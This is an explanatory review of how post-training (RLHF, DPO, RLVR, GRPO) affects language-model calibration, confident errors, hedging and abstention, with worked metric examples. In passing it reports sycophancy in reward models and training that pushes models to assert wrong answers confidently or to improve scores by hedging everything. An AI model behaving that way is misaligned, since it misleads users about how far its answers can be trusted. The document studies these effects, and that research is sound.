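# Training language models against confident errors: effects on calibration, hedging and abstention

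## Confidence, calibration and the ways to reduce confident errors

Many of the mistakes that large language models make are worded as confidently as correct answers. To reduce these confident errors, some developers build training data in which a confident wrong answer ranks last. Others subtract points for wrong answers, or have the model state its confidence as a number and score that number against whether the answer was correct.

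Training can reduce a model's confident errors without making it better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. The model can make fewer such errors by expressing less confidence in everything or by answering fewer questions. Researchers therefore can't tell from the number of confident errors alone whether the model has learned what it does not know. They can partly test this by checking whether the model's confidence is lower on the answers it gets wrong.

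### Where confidence shows

A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems, has models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and reports the share of wrong answers at 80 or above. The cut-off of 80 is a convention, and a lower one would count more errors as confident. In practice, the obvious safeguard of rechecking only the answers a model is unsure of misses these errors. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) compares this safeguard to a teacher who rechecks only the answers where a student hesitated, and so overlooks the mistakes the student made without hesitating.

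A model's confidence can show in four places. One is token probability, the probability the model assigns to each token of its answer as it generates it. For an answer of several tokens, researchers multiply these probabilities together, so four tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.66. Because this lowers the scores of long answers, a common correction takes the geometric mean instead, which is 0.9 in this example. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that token probability is the only confidence signal a model has by construction. Researchers have to elicit or interpret the others.

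Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) use a variant of the same idea in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model proposes an answer. The researchers then show it that answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability the model assigns to "true". This avoids a weakness of using the answer's token probability, which can be low merely because the same answer can be worded in many ways ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president").

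Stated confidence is a number or rating that the model writes, such as "I am 80% sure". Researchers can ask for it on almost any task, although the result depends on how they phrase the request. The model generates it like any other text, so training can change the stated confidence without changing the answer.

Hedges are words such as "I think" or "probably" that qualify an answer while still giving it. Readers can see hedges, unlike token probabilities, but hedges are hard to score because words like "probably" have no agreed numerical value. Blanket hedging, where a model qualifies right and wrong answers alike, doesn't help readers tell which answers to trust.

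Finally, a model may or may not answer a question. It abstains when it writes "I don't know", and its coverage is the share of questions it answers.

These signals can conflict within a single response. For example, a model may assign a low probability to its answer and still write "95%" after it. Anyone making a claim about confident errors therefore has to specify which signal they are using. The worked example below uses stated confidence, with 80% as the cut-off.

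### One hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and writes "95%" after every answer. All 40 wrong answers are confident errors.

The most familiar way to describe the problem is in terms of calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. For a calibrated model, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into one number. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

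ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here every answer falls into the same bin, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.35. With real data, the choice of bins affects the result, because a wide bin can mix overconfident and underconfident answers so that their gaps cancel. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothed estimate instead of bins. ECE figures calculated with different methods are not strictly comparable.

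The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In the example, each right answer scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and each wrong answer scores (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, which is 361 times as much. The average over the 100 answers is 0.3625. A model that wrote "50%" after every answer would score 0.25 however many it got right, so this model's stated confidence does worse than a constant that carries no information. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported confidence equals the true probability of being right.

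Discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, matters most here, but neither number isolates it. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, every pair is tied at 95%, so the AUROC is 0.5.

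Now suppose a developer trains this model to make fewer confident errors. Here are three ways the result might look.

**Change A.** The model gives the same 100 answers but writes "60%" after each one. This eliminates the confident errors. The ECE is zero because 60% of the answers are right, and the Brier score improves to 0.24. The AUROC is still 0.5 because every pair is still a tie. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can drive its ECE towards zero by always predicting its overall accuracy. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) also notes that a perfectly calibrated model may fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Change A still has some value, because a user who sees "60%" everywhere learns that the model is unreliable on these questions and may consult another source. However, the user does not learn which 40 answers to distrust.

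In **Change B**, the model still writes "95%" but declines half the questions at random. On average, it now gives 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Confident errors and errors per question asked have both halved, but the model also withholds 30 right answers it used to give. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is still 60%, and the ECE, Brier score and AUROC on those answers are also unchanged. A real model is unlikely to abstain at random, but it might abstain based on a feature of the question, such as its topic or phrasing, that is unrelated to whether its answer would be wrong. The figures would then be much the same.

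**Change C.** The model writes "90%" after 60 of its answers, of which 54 are right, and "15%" after the other 40, of which 6 are right. Both numbers match the accuracy of their group, so the ECE is zero, as in Change A. The Brier score drops to 0.105. The AUROC compares each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,836 of them (54 × 34), and another 528 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore 2,100/2,400, or 0.875.

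| | Questions answered | Right answers | Errors at 80% or more | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.35 | 0.3625 | 0.5 |
| Change A: "60%" every time | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Change B: declines half at random | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.3625 | 0.5 |
| Change C: "90%" or "15%" | 100 | 60 | 6 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.875 |

All three changes reduce confident errors, but the model learns which of its answers are doubtful only under Change C. Ranked by the number of confident errors, however, Change A comes first with none, while Change C has six.

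With Change C, a user can act on the stated confidence by discarding every answer marked "15%", a practice researchers call selective prediction. That leaves 60 answers, 54 of them right, so coverage is 60% and accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. The user gives up 6 right answers to avoid 34 wrong ones. Change B gave up 30 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones, as happens when abstentions are unrelated to whether the answers are right.

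The Brier score differs between Change A and Change C because it depends on both calibration and discrimination. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into three parts, which are calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and here equals 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The calibration term raises the score when confidence differs from accuracy, and the resolution term lowers it when the model sorts its answers into groups that differ in accuracy. The original model has a calibration term of 0.35² = 0.1225, so its score is 0.24 + 0.1225 = 0.3625. Change A reduces the calibration term to zero, which leaves 0.24. Change C does the same and also has a resolution term of 0.135, so its score is 0.24 − 0.135 = 0.105. A better Brier score after training is therefore weak evidence of better discrimination on its own, because a large part of the gain may come from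 lowering every confidence value by the same amount.

AUROC, by contrast, depends only on the ranking, and Kadavath and colleagues describe it as "indifferent to calibration". If "90%" in Change C is replaced with "99%" and "15%" with "80%", the ranking is the same and the AUROC is still 0.875, but the ECE rises to about 0.31 and all 40 wrong answers again count as confident errors. The model's stated confidence still helps to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the numbers are too high. A developer could correct this by mapping the two numbers onto lower ones, which is much easier than fixing the original model. That model writes "95%" after everything, so relabelling would not help to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

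A good AUROC leaves some doubt about what the model learned. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before seeing any answer, whether they would get a question right. They caution that such a model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it can answer the question. Either kind of knowledge helps a user decide which answers to check, but general difficulty is less reliable when the model is unusually strong or weak at that kind of question.

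### How training changes the answers

What the training rewards determines which of these changes a developer gets. Models first learn to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. The later stages are called post-training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) groups them into supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Current recipes repeat and interleave these. Some labs now also train several specialist models and then teach a single final model to imitate them all.

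**Supervised fine-tuning** shows the model example questions with good responses and trains it to predict the responses token by token. A model fresh from pretraining might follow "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, but after fine-tuning it answers. The objective is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually exclude the question from the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), so that the model learns only to produce the response. The model learns the wording of the responses as well as their content, including any hedges. The loss doesn't measure whether the model could have answered the question correctly without the example.

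**Preference training** uses judgments that one response is better than another. Its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs a second model, called a reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by human labelers. The labelers then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained the reward model to predict these preferences. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly.

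A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Training fits the scores so that σ(score 1 − score 2) predicts the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The reinforcement learning step then trains the language model to maximize the score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it was trained on. Nothing in this process checks facts, so if labelers prefer an assured wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher.

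**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can play that role. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss for one pair is:

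Loss = −log σ( β × log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β × log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

The first logarithm measures how far training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the starting point, and the second does the same for the rejected response. The constant β sets how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point. Before training, both ratios equal 1, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.47. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the largest updates.

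The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log probability, so it would be the same 0.47 if the log probability of the chosen response had fallen by 1 and that of the rejected one by 6. Lambert describes it as a known weakness that the probabilities of both responses often fall together, and that the freed probability can end up on responses that appear nowhere in the data. To discourage confident errors, a developer might pair a confident wrong answer, as the rejected response, with "I don't know" as the chosen one. DPO will make the wrong answer less likely relative to the abstention, but the loss does not take into account whether the model's answers to similar questions are usually right. If abstentions or hedges are the chosen response in most of the training pairs, a model can lower its loss by abstaining or hedging everywhere, much as in Changes A and B. Avoiding this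 requires pairs in which the confident answer is the chosen response when it is right.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** bases the reward directly on correctness. A program checks each answer, for instance by comparing the final number in a solution with the known result or by running code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, gives a fixed reward of 10 points for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A wrong answer therefore gets zero whether the model states 95% or 15% confidence, and so does "I don't know". Guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, so the break-even confidence threshold for answering is zero.

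**GRPO**, short for group relative policy optimization, is a popular algorithm for carrying out this kind of training, and it works with a reward model too. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. The method samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in that work) and grades each one against the rest of the group:

Advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If six answers in a group of ten are right and earn 1 point, three are wrong and earn 0, and one is an abstention that also earns 0, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each right answer then has an advantage of +0.82, while the wrong answers and the abstention each have −1.22, so the update discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a confident mistake. When all the answers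 in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A group of ten wrong answers to a question that is far too hard for the model therefore doesn't push it towards doubt. To do that, a developer has to score wrong answers below abstentions or make part of the reward depend on the model's stated confidence.

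## How token probabilities, stated confidence and hedging come apart

How far the signals of a model's confidence disagree about a single answer depends partly on how researchers measure each one.

### Five measurements of one answer

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and a model replies, "The capital is Sydney." The name is two tokens, "Syd" and "ney", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.98. The table gives invented but plausible results for five common measurements of the model's confidence in this wrong answer.

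| Measurement | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Takes the geometric mean over the answer's tokens, √(0.5 × 0.98) | 0.70 |
| P(True) | Shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of "True" | 0.60 |
| Sample agreement | Asks the question ten more times and counts how often "Sydney" comes back | 0.50 |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a percentage | 0.95 |
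| Graded wording | Has a second model score how decisive the sentence sounds, from 0 to 1 | 1.00 |

With a cut-off of 80%, "Sydney" counts as a confident error by stated confidence or wording, but not by any of the other measurements.

Predictable tokens can inflate the geometric mean. Here "ney" raises it from 0.5 to 0.7, but the token adds no evidence about which city is correct, because almost nothing else could follow "Syd".

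P(True) avoids this problem, but the model checks its answer with the same knowledge that produced it. If it learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably repeat the mistake. P(True) is also not reliably better than token probability. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), two small models gave opposite results on a set of science questions. P(True) had a better (lower) Brier score than token probability for Phi-2 (0.204 against 0.269) but a worse one for Qwen-1.5B (0.287 against 0.272).

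Using agreement between samples to measure confidence assumes that wrong answers vary more than right ones, so it misses errors that the model repeats. Post-training can worsen this problem by making samples more alike. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, P(True) and stated confidence on 50 hard science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at only 0.31, but there were too few questions to distinguish the three measures reliably. All three were weak predictors of correctness on competition mathematics.

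Models' stated confidence often varies little. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten responses per math problem from each of three models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the confidence stated for wrong answers also clustered at high values.

To grade hedging, researchers give a judge, usually another language model, example phrases scored by how decisive people find them, and it scores new sentences on the same scale. These scores reflect how a phrase sounds to people, but a model might consistently use "perhaps" to express a different level of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, it averaged the model's confidence,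 estimated from repeated samples, over the sentences that contained it. The averages differed little between hedges and shifted from task to task. The ranking of phrases looked fairly stable across tasks, but for most models much of that stability came from counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Unprompted hedges also predict errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.56 in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026).

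### Early results on stated confidence

In the first studies, stated confidence looked like the most promising of these signals. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow its answers to arithmetic problems with a confidence level, using its actual accuracy on each type of problem as the target. They trained it on addition and subtraction and tested it on other kinds of problem. On questions with several correct answers ("Name any prime number below 208"), stated confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.220, against 0.374 for token probability and 0.341 for a constant guess. But on multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than the constant guess (0.153) and worse than token probability (0.104).

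Lin and colleagues showed that a model could learn to state usable confidence in some new settings. However, the confidence targets used in training applied to types of question rather than single answers. They acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low-confidence label because most two-digit multiplication was hard for GPT-3.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, then found that chat models could state fairly well-calibrated confidence without any such fine-tuning. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, ECE was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for what they call the model's conditional probability. Most of the companies did not release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated the conditional probability from ten samples. They were therefore comparing stated confidence with sample agreement, although many later papers cite the result as evidence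 that stated confidence beats token probability.

The gain from using stated confidence was also mostly in calibration rather than ranking. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which is larger when a model's most confident answers are its most accurate. On the trivia questions, this area was 0.879 for stated confidence and 0.869 for the sampled probability. The difference was larger on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the areas were 0.545 and 0.418.

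Later work has made it harder to say in general whether token probability or stated confidence better predicts correctness. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. When the answer followed a bare question, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. When the answer followed the prompt that had produced it, token probability's average AUROC rose to 0.757, and the average token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed which signal had the clearly better AUROC. Kim and Kang recommend measuring token probability under the prompt that produced the answer when using it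 to decide whether a model should give that answer. They tested short answers without prior reasoning, mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Reasoning before the answer

Current models often write out long reasoning before they answer, which makes the answer's token probabilities a weaker signal of uncertainty. Each token's probability depends on all the text before it. If the reasoning ends with "so the capital must be Sydney", the model will give "Sydney" a probability near 1 in the final answer, even if it gave Sydney and Canberra similar probabilities several paragraphs earlier. The final probability reflects how well the answer follows from the reasoning.

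*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured confidence in the final answer after each step of the reasoning. Confidence was mostly near 0 or near 1, and the jump usually came at a single sentence. One Gemma 4 model often reached its final answer after only 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, so a long passage of apparent checking is poor evidence that the model was still undecided.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In some cases, a higher answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. Resampling the whole response, including the reasoning, is a limited remedy because reasoning also made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to be identical in all ten comparisons. Agreement among a reasoning model's samples is therefore weaker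 evidence of correctness than it might appear.

### The model's answer and the user's answer

Stated confidence also depends on context. Chat models receive text divided into user turns and model turns. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether a model judges an answer differently when it appears in the model's own turn.

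The researchers gave six open models four-option questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They placed one option either in the model's turn, as if the model had just chosen it, or in the user's turn, as part of the question. The model then gave its confidence that the option was correct. They repeated this for all four options and measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

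| How the model gave its confidence | Rise in average confidence, own turn against user's turn | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

Exactly one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total was roughly 198–315%, depending on the method, when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and 135–243% when they were presented as the user's. Models averaged 50–79% confidence in the options presented as their own answers, though only a quarter of those options were correct.

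At least three of the four "own" answers to each question were not the model's choice, so this experiment mainly measures the effect of placing an answer in the model's turn. The prompt wording also differed between the two conditions, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". But the effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, and on open-ended questions, where ECE was 0.063 to 0.181 higher on average for answers in the model's turn.

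Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking for its confidence. This is easy to do and reduces overconfidence. But it may work much like Change A in the worked example, where the model lowered its confidence in everything. When three-quarters of the options are wrong, any general drop from such high confidence improves ECE and usually the Brier score. The researchers also plotted confidence separately for right and wrong options and generally saw no clear distinction between the two, so there is little reason to think the new framing improves discrimination.

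Kim and Kang found a related bias without changing turns. They gave models answers to rate without saying who had written them. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about the same confidence as the correct answer. Some of the extra confidence may therefore arise because the model is rating an answer it would have given anyway.

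### Confidence as readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) proposes that stated confidence mainly reflects whether a model would stand by its answer. In the experiment, a model answered a question, then rated its confidence in a separate step. Later it was given its answer again and chose between passing it on to a fictitious user and replacing it with "I don't know". The earlier prompts did not mention this choice.

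Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well each confidence signal predicted whether an answer was right and whether the model would commit to it. In four models without reasoning, ratings on a verbal scale predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65. Their AUROC for commitment was higher, by a median of 0.13. Token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and predicted commitment about equally well.

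Stated confidence can predict commitment better than correctness even when it is an honest estimate of correctness, so the gap alone doesn't show that it contains anything else. For example, if a model commits whenever its estimate exceeds 70%, its stated confidence predicts commitment perfectly but correctness only imperfectly, since some answers at 75% are wrong. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49), so stated confidence seems to contain something related to commitment and unrelated to being right.

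Evidence from the internal activations of one model, Gemma 4 31B, is consistent with this. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on activations from just after the model answered. They predicted whether it would later commit to its answer or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with low stated confidence made the model abstain more, even after Kumaran removed the direction's overlap with token probability.

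The evidence is less complete for reasoning models. The gap between predicting commitment and predicting correctness was similar in these models, but token probability is a poor benchmark for them, and stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in 4 of 7 comparisons. Commitment was also related to correctness, since every model abstained more often on its wrong answers than on its right ones. Still, if Kumaran is right, training on stated confidence could change how readily a model answers without teaching it much about which answers are wrong.

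### Training one signal to match another

A developer might try to make a model's stated confidence and token probability agree. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, did this with DPO. They had a model answer a multiple-choice question and state its confidence, and they recorded the probability of the answer token. The rejected response was the original, and the chosen response was a copy with the stated number replaced by the token probability. For example, if a model wrote "95%" after an answer with a probability of 0.70, the chosen response would contain the same answer followed by "70%".

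The method brought stated confidence and token probabilities closer together in only one of three models. In Gemma-2-9B, the average gap between them fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points, but it grew from 23.0 to 48.9 points in Mistral-7B and from 38.7 to 44.0 in Llama-3.2-3B. Both measures were already mostly between 90% and 100% in Gemma before training, and Zhang and colleagues warn that some of the improvement may reflect a collapse towards high values.

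They did not measure whether stated confidence became better calibrated against correctness. Bringing it closer to token probability helps only if token probability is the more accurate of the two to begin with. The model in the worked example gets 60 of 100 answers right and writes "95%" after each. If its token probability is 0.97 throughout, perfect alignment would make it write "97%" instead. The gap between the two signals would disappear, but ECE would rise from 0.35 to 0.37 and AUROC would stay at 0.5. If a reasoning model's final tokens nearly always have a probability near 1, training with this method would lead it to state near-certainty whether it was right or wrong.

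### What a study has to measure

Showing that training improved calibration requires comparing confidence with correctness on the same questions before and after training. If a model's stated percentages become better calibrated, that is not evidence that its token probabilities or hedges did too. The prompt, the turn in which the answer appears and the formula for combining token probabilities should also stay the same, since Kim and Kang found that changing the prompt alone can reverse a comparison.

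A study also has to report discrimination, because calibration can improve without it. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalized the squared error of its stated confidence, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had only shifted among a few confidence values it often used.

Accuracy also affects ECE, and training often changes a model's answers as well as its confidence. If the model in the worked example improved from 60 right answers to 80 but still wrote "95%" every time, its ECE would fall from 0.35 to 0.15 even though its stated confidence had not changed. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by holding GPT-3's answers fixed and scoring only the confidence. Where that isn't possible, a study can at least report accuracy alongside ECE.

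When a model declines a question, there is no answer to score. Coverage measures how many questions the model answered, but not whether it would have got the others wrong. One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) asks a model that has written "I don't know" for its best guess and its confidence in that guess. Researchers can then check whether these guesses are less accurate than the answers the model chose to give.

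## How ordinary post-training makes models overconfident

Large language models are often well calibrated before post-training. Kadavath and colleagues found this for base models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, provided the options were lettered and the model saw all of them before choosing. The probabilities the models gave to the letters roughly matched how often those answers were right, and the match generally improved with model size.

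Much of the explanation lies in the pretraining loss. Suppose a model cannot tell the questions in some group apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for 40%. If the model gives A a probability of p and B the rest, its average loss is:

Average loss = −0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

Suppose the next token is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and a model gives A probability p and B the rest. The average cross-entropy loss used in pretraining is lowest, at 0.67, when p is 0.6. Raising p to 0.99 would increase it to 1.85, because the loss would be very large whenever B was right. Cross-entropy is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model minimizes its expected loss by matching the true token probabilities. Post-training often replaces it with objectives that lack this property. Reward models tend to score confident wording higher. The DPO loss keeps falling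 as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, without limit. A reward for correctness alone is highest when the model always gives the answer it considers most likely, however unsure it is.

### Reward models and confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a response's stated confidence affects the score a reward model gives it. They used the RewardBench benchmark, which pairs each prompt with a better (chosen) and a worse (rejected) response. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of a response, choosing the number at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. They compared the scores of two copies of a response that differed only in this line.

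An ideal reward model would score good responses higher when they came with a high confidence rating, and bad responses higher when they came with a low one. The reward models consistently scored both kinds higher with the high rating. When Leng and colleagues gave the rejected response the high rating and the chosen response the low one, the reward models also picked the rejected response much more often than they did without ratings. One of the models was a version of Tulu 2 trained with DPO, whose own probabilities can serve as a reward model.

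Preference data rarely contain explicit confidence ratings, so these lines were unfamiliar text for the reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with ordinary hedges. They gave five reward models answers that began with "The answer is" and the same answers beginning with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging a right answer made it, on average, 22.6 percentage points less likely to score higher than a wrong one.

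The penalty for hedging was large even in Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. It scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time on grade-school math and 46.3% of the time on MMLU, so training a language model with it on these questions would usually reward a direct mistake more than a hedged right answer. Hedging also lowered the score of a wrong answer more often than not in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and dataset.

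The penalty also depended little on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct wording of the right answer higher for 99.7% of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it did not.

Still, the level of confidence that reward models score highest can depend weakly on whether the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues also added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence ratings to answers and checked which rating each reward model scored highest. The rank correlation between that rating and correctness ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. Deleting one direction from a reward model's internal activations removed most of the penalty on hedges, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The penalty therefore seems largely separate from how these models score quality.

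A related bias, sycophancy, is the tendency to favor answers that the user suggests. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that each reward model otherwise got right. When the user proposed a wrong answer, the reward models still scored agreement highest in 24–63% of cases. Training on such scores could teach a language model to assert an answer despite good grounds for doubting it.

Fein and colleagues did not train any language models with these reward models, but Leng and colleagues measured how preference training changes stated confidence. They asked two models, before and after preference training, to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on commonsense questions. The ratings were fairly spread out before the training and mostly near the top of the scale after it. In their own training runs, standard RLHF generally raised accuracy, but it also raised the ECE of stated confidence and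 lowered its AUROC. The models therefore became more confident overall and worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Why the DPO loss keeps falling

DPO can pick up the same biases from its preference pairs, and its loss can also push probabilities to extremes. Write Δ for the gap between the two changes in log probability, which is how much more the chosen response has gained than the rejected one since training began. The loss for one pair is then −log σ(βΔ), and its gradient is:

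Change in loss per unit of Δ = −β × σ(−βΔ)

Since σ is positive for every finite input, this gradient is always negative. Widening the gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimizes it.

To see what this can do to confidence, suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.5 on each of two answers and considers no others. The probability of the chosen answer is then σ(Δ). With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss and gradient change as follows:

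| Gap (Δ) | Probability of the chosen answer | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.55 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.31 | 0.027 |
| 50 | Almost exactly 1 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

When the model's confidence reaches 95%, the gradient is still 85% of its original size. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the target token, so by then it would have dropped to about 9% of its original size.

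If the data recorded disagreement between labelers, the DPO loss would have a minimum, but the model would be very confident there. For example, if 70% of people preferred one answer and 30% the other, and the data contained both judgments, the loss would be lowest where βΔ = log(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. With β at 0.1, the gap Δ is then 8.5 and the probability of the majority's answer is 0.9998. Many preference datasets contain only one judgment per pair, in which case the loss has no minimum.

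*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to facts that the starting model does not know, where the two answers begin with roughly equal probabilities. It concludes that DPO drives the model towards certainty about one of them. A widening gap alone does not show this, because the gap can also widen while both answers become less likely.

The gradient also shrinks as the gap grows, so the amount of training matters. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on 3,000 preference pairs and tested it on 22,267 factual questions. One pass through the data slightly raised the number of wrong answers with a probability of 0.95 or more, from 1,615 to 1,641. In their longer runs, the number reached 2,409 after eight passes and 2,137 after ten, while accuracy fell from 47.6% after the first pass to 42.9% after the tenth. In this setup, leaving the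 gap unlimited was harmful mainly when training was long. Huang and colleagues propose a version of DPO that caps the gap.

### When only correctness earns a reward

RLVR avoids the biases of reward models but can still cause overconfidence. To see why, return to the questions where A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. If the model answers A with probability p, its expected reward is:

Expected reward = 0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 × p

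If A is the correct answer to 60% of a set of similar questions and B is correct for the rest, a model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is right on 52% of them, while a model that always answers A is right on 60%. Always choosing the likelier answer improves accuracy, but the model then gives A a token probability of 1, which no longer reflects the 40% of questions it gets wrong.

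A lucky guess also earns the same reward as an answer the model knows, and GRPO can give it a larger update. If one of ten sampled answers is right by luck, the average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the lucky answer has an advantage of +3. If nine of the ten are right, each right answer has an advantage of only +0.33. The larger update makes the correct answer more likely on that training question, but it may also teach the model to commit to guesses on other questions, where they may be wrong.

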